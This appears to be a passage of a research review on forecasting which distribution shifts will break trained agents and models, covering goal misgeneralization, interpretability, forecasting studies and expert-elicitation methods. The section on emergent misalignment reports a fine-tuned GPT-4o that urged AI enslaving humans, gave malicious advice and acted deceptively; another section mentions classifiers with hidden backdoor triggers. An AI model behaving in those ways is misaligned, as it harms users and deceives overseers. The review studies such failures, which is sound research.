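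Researchers have used the same kind of reasoning to anticipate wrong goals in game-playing agents. In one game, which Langosco and colleagues built from a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, an agent collects keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. If keys are scarce in training, an agent that gathers every key it sees will do well, so one might expect it to keep gathering them when they are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys and then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The method succeeded here, but the researchers were looking for striking examples, and successes alone don't show how often such reasoning raises false alarms.

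### Looking inside the agent

If an agent's internal workings show what it relies on, they might also show which changes will harm it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on the game CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their agent had trained on randomly generated levels for about two billion time steps and failed only about one level in 200. Its network chose actions and also estimated the value of each moment in the game, which is roughly the agent's chance of reaching the coin.

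The researchers used attribution, which divides that estimate among the activations of a layer inside the network. If *a* is the list of activations and *F*(*a*) the resulting estimate, the share belonging to the activation *aᵢ* is

*aᵢ* × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*αa*)/∂*aᵢ* d*α*.

The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's contribution along the way. These contributions sum to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0). Hilton and colleagues grouped the contributions into features that responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects, and coloured the game image to show where each feature raised or lowered the estimate.

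These maps helped to explain particular failures. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. The agent had no memory, so anything it could not see did not affect its next move. That suggests testing shifts such as levels where enemies hide hazards more often. The maps also exposed errors that did not change the agent's behaviour. For example, the estimate once dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

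Hilton and colleagues then tested the maps by predicting that, if the buzzsaw feature detected buzzsaws, removing it would make the agent run into them but leave its other skills intact. They edited the network so that later layers ignored the feature, and ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each. Failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures barely changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent hit them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map had not shown.

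Nobody used the maps to find the shift that later made CoinRun well known. Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could raise its estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with similar results. They were explaining why some attributions in the maps had odd signs, not warning about levels where the coin and wall are separated. Langosco and colleagues later tested the published agent on levels with the coin moved, and it ran past the coin, as their own agent did. When they applied the attribution tools to these levels, the coin generally no longer counted in favour of success. Their levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. Even so, a map made under nominal conditions had shown the coin as important to an agent that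 ignored it on the new levels.

A HAZOP would have had a good chance of listing this shift, because applying "where else" to the coin's position produces it. It would also have listed "no coin", "two coins" and many other shifts, without indicating which would break the agent.

Maps may also be hardest to read for the agents most likely to fail. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed 62–64% of new ones, and the two researchers who inspected them could interpret between 4% and 53% of their features. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new ones, and the researchers could interpret 70–96% of their features. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation of the pattern highly unproven. But if the pattern is general, agents with narrow training will be more fragile and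 harder to interpret.

### How well explanations predict failures

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a more systematic test, which used image classifiers instead of agents. Denain and Steinhardt obtained 24 models with known abnormalities and trained 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. Ten of the abnormal models usually had visibly lower accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 looked nearly normal except on particular inputs. Some of these had learned to use a number printed in the corner of the image, some had a hidden trigger that caused errors, and some had been trained without images of a certain class of object, such as backpacks.

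The test covered five ways of visualizing what a model responds to. For each image, Denain and Steinhardt scored the abnormal model by dividing its visualization's distance from the normal models' visualizations by the distance of the normal ones from one another. They counted a model as detected if its average score over 50 images was higher than every normal model's. Nearly all of the obvious cases met this criterion. Among the 14 subtle ones, the best method detected seven and the worst detected four. No method detected a model with a missing class, though such a model got every image of that class wrong.

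In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the visualizations looked most abnormal on the images that caused problems. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen problem image would look more abnormal than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four of the five methods scored at least 0.94 for every hidden trigger. Across all methods and abnormalities, however, 54% of scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance.

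The test was also easier than drawing up a list of shifts. Denain and Steinhardt supplied the problem images, while a forecaster would have to think of them, and few forecasters have a dozen normal copies of their model to compare. In a 2022 talk, *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, Steinhardt called the results "largely negative". He also described a more promising approach, in which a language model describes the difference between two datasets. This helped to identify shortcuts that models rely on and to build a shift that broke a model, but it needs samples from both datasets.

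Later work has had more success by looking for the steps of a computation instead of the important parts of an image. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to use its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, and lists prediction in unseen situations among the field's goals. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests such predictions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is again a language model and not an agent.

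In one task, Huang and colleagues had a model complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research found that models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or second name and then copying the name in that position. To predict whether the model will complete a new sentence correctly, Huang and colleagues take the internal signal for the position from that sentence and insert it into sentences the model has already completed correctly. If the model then picks the name in the matching position, the mechanism is probably working, and they predict a correct answer.

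Huang and colleagues tried this method on ten shifts across five tasks, and it gave the best predictions on eight. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a correct answer higher than a wrong one. When the names came from another language, the method scored 0.997, while the model's confidence scored 0.77 at best. When a task about price ranges used a different currency sign, the method scored 0.86 and confidence scored 0.63. The method had no advantage over confidence on multiple-choice exam questions, which cover so many subjects that researchers know little about any mechanism they share.

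Somebody still has to list the possible shifts before making these predictions. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that they already knew would lower accuracy, and they needed the new inputs to make each prediction. The method can identify which answers are likely to be wrong under a different currency sign, but only if somebody thinks to test that change.

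## How well people forecast failures unaided

Once a shift is on the list, the easiest way to forecast its effect is to ask people who know the agent. Researchers have rarely recorded such forecasts and compared them with the results. The closest example is an experiment with a simulated mouse in a maze. Larger studies have asked people to predict which questions a language model will answer correctly. This is a related skill, but it does not involve an agent acting in changed surroundings.

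### The mouse and the cheese

In the research on goal misgeneralization described earlier, Langosco and colleagues trained one maze agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. They trained others with the cheese at a random place in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues, because going to the corner often misses the cheese when the region is large. In CoinRun, by contrast, when Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins throughout the level. Someone who used the CoinRun result to forecast the maze result would have underestimated how much the cheese's position had to vary in training.

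*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the agent trained with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. The agent saw a picture of the whole maze and started at the bottom left. By the end of training, it reached the cheese almost every time. The distribution shift was to place the cheese anywhere in the maze.

This team issued the call for forecasts mentioned earlier, which included a form. At least five people posted forecasts, including the one who had already talked with the team. Many of the questions concerned the "decision square", the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top-right corner. Some mazes have no such fork because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route through them gives little evidence of which of the two it is pursuing.

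Mini and colleagues then analysed about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always forecast success would have been right that often. To do better, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The agent was more likely to take the cheese when these distances were short. On mazes not used to fit it, the formula was right 82.4% of the time.

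The table compares some of the forecasts with these results.

| Forecast | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the cheese more often if the cheese is nearer the corner in a straight line | 90% | Right |
| It does so more often if the cheese is fewer steps from the decision square | 73% | Right |
| It does so more often if the cheese is nearer the decision square in a straight line | 70% | Probably right |
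| It does so more often if the cheese is fewer steps from the corner | 92% | Unscorable |
| It does so more often if the decision square is nearer the corner in a straight line | 35% | Right to doubt it |
| The agent plans toward a single goal | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Right to doubt it |
| It has several goals that different situations activate | 20%, 40%, 60% | Unscorable |
| It turns toward the cheese only within about five squares | None given | Wrong |

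The first five probabilities come from one person. On the three distances in the team's formula, this forecaster's Brier score is 0.06, far better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is less certain than the other two, because leaving it out did not reduce accuracy when the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs.

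The same forecaster was most confident about the number of steps from the cheese to the corner. On its own, this distance helps predict the agent's choice in the expected direction. But the question was about its effect with the other distances held constant, and in that analysis the direction reverses. Such reversals are untrustworthy because the distances are closely related to one another, and the team declined to interpret this one. Counting it as a miss would raise the forecaster's Brier score on the four questions to 0.255, slightly worse than always answering 50%, so whether the forecaster appears skilled depends on how this one ambiguous question is scored.

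The written descriptions also varied in accuracy. One person expected the agent to head for the top right and to divert to the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the training region, which fits the strongest of the three factors. The forecaster who had talked with the team expected a sharp cut-off at about five squares from the cheese and thought that only straight-line distance would matter, but the effect was gradual and the number of steps mattered too. A third person predicted that the agent would go directly to the cheese in small mazes and to the corner first in large ones, with a sudden switch at some size. Maze size is not one of the three published factors, so it is unclear whether this forecast was right.

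The form offered three options for the agent's goals: a single goal, several goals that different situations activate, or "something else weirder than both". The four people who gave numbers all thought a single goal unlikely, and Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent has several. But in some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, which might count as something weirder, and the form did not define that option. The form's writers also favoured a theory that predicts several goals. An outside judge or a written rule for deciding would have made the question fairer.

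The forecasters seem to have underrated how easily the agent could be steered by editing its network's activations. They gave chances of 10% to 40% that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. Mini and colleagues found that raising one activation out of 32,768, or about 0.003%, often sent the mouse toward a chosen place. This did not work for every place, and most of the forecasters had answered a version of the question that did not say how often it had to work, so this forecast is also hard to score.

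The form left out the most useful question, which was how often the agent would reach the cheese after the shift, so nobody had to predict whether the shift would break it. The forecasters did show that people can name some of the conditions that make a wrong goal more likely. But there were so few forecasters, one of them partly informed, that we can't tell from their answers how reliably people do this.

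### A quiz about GPT-4

Many more people have forecast the successes and failures of language models. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public quiz in which players read a task and enter the probability that GPT-4 solved it. The tasks include naming the capital of France, solving a Wordle, finding the best move in tic-tac-toe and writing JavaScript. The quiz scores players by log loss, and answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69.

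A results page that Carlini's site stored for one player also lists the other players' average loss on each of the 28 tasks. They did better than a constant forecast of 50% on only two tasks, the capital of France and an integration problem. Their average loss over all the tasks was about 1.40, equivalent to giving the correct outcome a probability of 25% every time. Their highest average loss was 2.39, equivalent to a probability of 9%, on a task involving the word "hello" in ASCII characters.

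These averages probably understate what the players knew, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. The player whose page it is gave 13 answers with 99.9% confidence. Ten were right and added almost nothing to the player's total loss, while the three wrong ones added 6.91 each and made up 60% of it. The player's average loss was 1.23 over all 28 tasks, but 0.55 over the other 25. The Brier score for the same answers, calculated from the listed losses, is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

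The player had some idea of which tasks GPT-4 could solve, but not enough to do well on this set even without overconfidence. Ten of the 13 most confident answers were right, so the best single probability for all of them would have been 77%. Using it would have reduced the average loss to 0.74, still slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Careless answers can also distort the averages. On the question about the capital of France, the other players' average loss was 0.12. It would have been the same if everyone had been almost certain that GPT-4 knew the answer, but 1.7% had typed the probability for the wrong outcome by mistake or as a joke.

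Neither the players nor the tasks were a random sample. The players were people who found the quiz and chose to take it, with nothing at stake. Carlini invites readers to submit questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses" in GPT-4, which suggests that the quiz favored tasks on which people tend to mispredict GPT-4's results. The same players might easily have beaten 50% on ordinary tasks. Carlini also warns that the quiz dates from August 2023 and covers GPT-4 as it was at launch. It is therefore better evidence about human overconfidence than about what current models can do.

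A list of possible shifts has a similar bias. An engineer who asks colleagues only about strange shifts will find their forecasts poor, even if the colleagues judge common shifts well, so a test of forecasters needs to include both kinds.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

People try a model on a few tasks and infer how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples of it in an online survey. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, which cover subjects such as law, mathematics and literature, and puzzles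 designed to be hard for models. The survey did not name any model.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for example, from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. To find more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then used more of those pairs in the survey. The 19,000 examples therefore overstate how often people generalize, but they do show that people generalize in predictable ways. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

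A model's success on one problem can mislead people about how it will do on a similar one. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out a player's position in a soccer puzzle after several players had traded places, but got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. Respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the other puzzle too.

Vafa and colleagues argue that this can make a stronger model do worse on the work people give it. They define performance in use as

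Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h* is the share of its work that people give model *f* in the form of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions, so a model that answers more of them correctly can only gain. When people choose the questions, the mix depends on what they believe about the model.

Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its user notices this, gives it 100 arithmetic problems and gets 100 correct answers. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 problems each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets only 200 of the 300 right, even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

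To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared how eight models performed with how people expected them to perform, as estimated by BERT. If *b* is the belief that a model will answer a question correctly, the score for that question is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. They add up these scores and divide by the highest possible total. α is how bad it is to trust a wrong answer relative to passing up a right one. With α = 1, the user relies on the model whenever *b* is at least 50%, and with α = 99, only when it is at least 99%. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at 99%, 0.379. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

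The reversal is weak evidence for this. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores fall between 0.379 and 0.392, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from simulated beliefs. Much simpler beliefs would produce similar scores. Someone who gave every question a 60% chance of being answered correctly, whatever the model, would score 0.57 at the 50% threshold on a model that gets 85% of answers right, and 0.47 on one that gets 35% right. At the 99% threshold, they would score about 0.4 on both. The scores may therefore reflect beliefs that barely distinguish between right and wrong answers, more than any special overconfidence about GPT-4. Such beliefs would also make for poor forecasts, because a forecaster has to say which cases will fail, not just how many.

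### When easy questions are hard for a model

A natural rule of thumb is that a model will fail first on the questions people find hardest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) checks this rule with 136 families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 current models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families when success required answering all four versions correctly four times each.

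Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one model fail, so these rates do not measure how often models fail on easy questions. Their comparison of models with people is more useful to forecasters. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions without a calculator or the internet. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories.

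A forecaster who ranked these categories by how hard people find them would have done worse than one who ranked them at random. The selection of questions may exaggerate this, since the writers looked for questions that were easy for people and hard for models. The human and model figures also come from different sets of questions, because Kelly and colleagues dropped many candidates before the final test. But the five models they used while writing the questions had the same order of difficulty across broad categories on all 315 candidates. At the least, how hard people find a category is an unreliable guide to how hard it will be for current models.

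Looking closely at individual questions may not help much either. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions together caused only 11 failures, though reviewers had checked that all four used the same logic and had clear answers. Failing one version of a question also only weakly predicts whether a model will fail the others.

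Other models' failures are a better guide. In families where at least three models failed, the worst version accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random version. Testing rewordings on an older model can therefore help predict which ones a new model will fail on. These were single questions, not agent tasks, but the comparison of six models described earlier suggests that a ranking of shifts can carry over from one model to another for robots too.

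People might still learn a model's odd weaknesses by watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

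Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who took the observed success rates at face value would have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents, so participants were right to lower their bids after more errors, but lowered them by less than the rates would justify. That may be reasonable, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, but average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. We can't tell from the average bids whether participants learned which diagrams would fail, which a forecaster would need to know.

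### A result that experts did not expect

Questions about wrong goals may be even harder to forecast, because they concern what a model has learned to do and not only what it can do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

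Before publishing the original study of emergent misalignment, the researchers asked experts to predict its outcome. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) write in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the responses showed the result was highly unexpected. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, told 80,000 Hours that this was a "little survey" and that the respondents did not know there was a surprising result. He was not aware of any theory that had predicted the result.

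Specialists answered the survey before they knew the result, which avoids hindsight bias, so it is good evidence that the result surprised them. It is much weaker evidence of how often specialists are surprised. Researchers have little reason to run such a survey when their results are what everyone expected, and a group that is nearly always right could still be wrong in one memorable case.

The size of the effect also depends on how one measures it. In a comment on the post by Turner and colleagues, a reader argued that the evidence for broad misalignment was weaker than it looked. The reader said that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions the original researchers had selected, but only 5.7% of the time on questions they had registered in advance. A version of GPT-4o that had been jailbroken, or altered to comply with harmful requests, gave them 5.2% of the time without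 training on insecure code. The reader added that the rate was only about 5% in Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model.

Turner and colleagues produced a stronger effect by training models instead on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 67% for the most affected open model in the original study. The reader objected that going from bad medical advice to other bad advice is a much smaller jump than going from code to advice. The researchers replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still a long way from suggesting that someone murder their husband.

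This disagreement affects how to score the experts. If the question had been whether training on insecure code would make a model give misaligned answers at least 10% of the time, the reader's figures would make the right answer for GPT-4o yes with the selected questions and no with the registered ones. The answer can also depend on the model. Turner and colleagues note that insecure code had this effect on the version of Qwen built for programming but not on the standard chat version. An expert who called the result unlikely could be right or wrong depending on details the forecast left out.

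### Asking experts about a list of shifts

There seems to be no published study in which experts estimated the probability that each shift on a named list would break a particular agent, and every shift was then tested. The nearest evidence on expert judgment comes from studies in which experts predict which of two research ideas will work better. Whether several experts together predict better than one is a separate question.

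Such a study might not need new robot trials, because Majumdar and colleagues have already measured how two robot policies perform under twelve changed conditions. Roboticists who had not seen the results could watch each policy work under nominal conditions, read descriptions of the twelve changes, then rank them and estimate the success rate under each. Researchers could compare the rankings with one by someone who had never worked with robots, and the estimates with a forecast that success rates will not change. If the experts did no better than these baselines, there would be little reason to consult them before running a test. If they did much better, a team could use their forecasts to decide which conditions to test first.

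## Structured elicitation of expert forecasts

A team that asks several experts which shifts will break its agent has to combine their answers. In an ordinary meeting, one confident speaker can sway people who have not yet made up their minds. Structured elicitation replaces the meeting with a fixed procedure for collecting and combining probability judgments. The evidence that such procedures work comes from ecology, engineering risk and attempts to repeat social science experiments, not from work on trained agents.

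### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, a facilitator gives every expert the same evidence and asks for a private estimate with written reasons. The facilitator then circulates the answers without names, and the experts privately revise their own. After two or more rounds, the facilitator averages the final estimates or takes their median.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a Delphi study with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Experts use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree at the end, which *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* presents as a protection against groupthink.

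When the answer is a quantity, experts using the IDEA protocol give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The facilitator converts all the ranges to the same confidence level to make them comparable. Suppose an expert expects a robot to succeed 60% of the time and is 50% confident that the rate will be between 50% and 70%. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives 44% to 76%. The expert can change this range if it looks wrong.

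Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 76 people to forecast measurements such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later scored 13 of the forecasts. Before any discussion, the median group's error was about a quarter lower than the median individual's. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after. Some of the gain came from correcting large mistakes, such as one participant's forecast of 60 starfish per survey tow, which they cut to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14.

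The same procedure also helped with yes-or-no questions. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), five groups of five people, mostly early-career psychologists, forecast whether 25 published findings had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Individuals' Brier scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 before discussion, which lowered them by 0.03 on average. Discussion improved 254 estimates, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged.

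Neither study had a control group that made a second estimate without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. None of the studies cited here measured the accuracy of a Delphi without discussion, so these two studies are also the best evidence for Delphi.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst chooses questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that the expert thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest.

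The expert's statistical accuracy score measures how well the answers fit that pattern, and a separate score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores and can be zero. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the three numbers instead can produce a range that the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6.

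Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, on subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets and food poisoning. About three quarters of the experts judged their own uncertainty badly enough to fail a standard statistical test. Cooke et al. weighted the experts by their answers to 80% of each study's test questions, then scored the weighted forecasts on the rest. These forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke invented the weighting method, but the evidence is extensive and comes from practising professionals.

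Combining experts' full distributions reduces error more than weighting the experts by performance does. Averaging the experts' median estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted one. Equal weights made errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did (1.65/1.46), and that comparison seems to use the same questions that set the weights, which favours performance weighting. A team without test questions can therefore get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining them into an equally weighted distribution.

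### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it as a way to bring out doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves. Before a team deploys a robot, for example, each member would imagine that the robot had done badly in its first month and privately write down the causes. The members would then take turns reading their lists aloud.

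None of the studies cited here tested whether a premortem makes forecasts more accurate. A premortem produces causes of failure, not probabilities, so its natural use is to find shifts the team has left off its list. Imagining a failure in detail might also make it seem more likely, which is a reason to ask for probabilities in a separate step.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on an outcome. A contract might pay one token if a shift breaks the agent and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks a break is 70% likely can expect to profit by buying at any price below 0.70 tokens. The latest price serves as the group's forecast.

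*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would hold up when the studies were repeated. The researchers first answered a survey and then traded in prediction markets. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of findings and survey averages for 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. The markets' mean absolute error was significantly lower, at 0.384 against 0.423 for the surveys.

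However, absolute error favors exaggerated forecasts, and the market prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. Using the share of survey respondents who thought success more likely than not as the forecast reduced the survey's error to 0.39. The means, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, a small advantage for the markets.

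Trading also does not always improve on the opening prices. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes markets whose opening prices were based on the strength of the original statistical evidence for each finding. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%, although the uncertainty ranges of a related accuracy measure overlap widely. A small laboratory would also have trouble finding enough traders. In the markets that Gordon and colleagues studied, it took 69 trades to achieve 90% of the improvement. To match that, ten colleagues would each have to make about seven trades on every shift.

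### Why more experts may not help

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between experts but leaves the ones they share. In the surveys Gordon and colleagues analysed, the average forecast was that 61% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Adding equally optimistic respondents would not have closed that gap.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports an extreme case involving A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors to see which does better. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience running such tests picked the winners from 50 pairs of pages. The original page had won half the tests and the changed page the other half. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Their most confident answers were right 49.3% of the time.

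They nevertheless agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation of their votes was 0.54, meaning that about half of the variation in the votes came from differences between tests and the rest from experts voting differently on the same test. This correlation determines how many independent experts the panel is worth. If each of *n* estimates has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

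σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 15 experts and a correlation of 0.54, *m* is 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54) = 15/8.56, or about 1.8 independent experts. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so even an unlimited number of experts with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 1.9 independent experts.

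| Correlation | 5 experts | 15 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.54 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The experts' agreement suggests shared error because their votes had no detectable relation to the results. Agreement alone would not prove this, since experts who all knew the answers would also agree. The study is exploratory and comes from a company that sells software for predicting A/B tests. With only 50 tests, its results are also compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 58%.

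Forecasters who talk to one another may share more errors. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, analysed the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. Three forecasters were all wrong about 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual skill, pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. For groups of three, the ratio was 1.21. Forecasters who had the same training but were on different teams showed no such increase.

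People may not have joined teams at random, so teammates might have thought alike from the start. Discussion may also make each member more accurate, as it seems to have done in the IDEA studies, even if the remaining errors are more alike. Still, the result is a reason to record private estimates before discussion, and to give everyone the same probability lesson without worrying that it will make their errors more alike.

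Two other studies found little benefit from large panels. When Hemming and colleagues pooled the forecasts of all 58 people who had finished both rounds, the result was no more accurate than an average group of five to nine. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no relation between the accuracy of crowd forecasts and the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question. Those forecasts only narrowly beat chance. A robotics team that already has five engineers from one laboratory would probably gain more from adding a camera technician or an operator from another site than from adding five more engineers from the same laboratory.

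### Use on AI risks

Researchers have begun to use these procedures for AI, mainly to estimate the harm AI might do. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts followed IDEA to estimate how likely a group would be to develop malware successfully with a language model's help. The researchers told them the hardest task the model could solve on a cybersecurity test, then asked again, supposing it could solve harder ones. As in a shift forecast, the experts used a model's performance in one setting to predict a result in another. But the result depended on what criminals would do with the model, which is hard to check.

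*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much work structured elicitation can involve. One model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Two rounds took weeks or months. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi that began with 272 experts, of whom 214 finished. They estimated how severe various harms would be over five years, so nobody can score their answers yet.

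None of the exercises cited here tested any of these procedures on forecasts of which shifts would break an agent.

### A proposed session

The following session is an untested proposal for an agent with ten candidate shifts. Suppose the agent is a cup-stacking robot and the shifts include a table raised by 5 cm and lights at 40% of normal intensity. The team will run 20 trials under each shift and count fewer than ten successes as a break. Ten experts take part, in two groups of five that do not communicate with each other. A facilitator who makes no forecasts runs the session.

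1. **Calibration questions.** The experts watch earlier robots work under normal conditions and then forecast their success rates under 12 past shifts, giving the three numbers that Cooke's method requires. The facilitator knows the results and the experts do not. Twelve is about the average number of test questions in the studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed.
2. **Premortem.** The experts watch the new robot under normal conditions, imagine that it has failed in its first month, and privately write down why. Any new shifts go on a separate list for later testing, so that the ten questions stay fixed.
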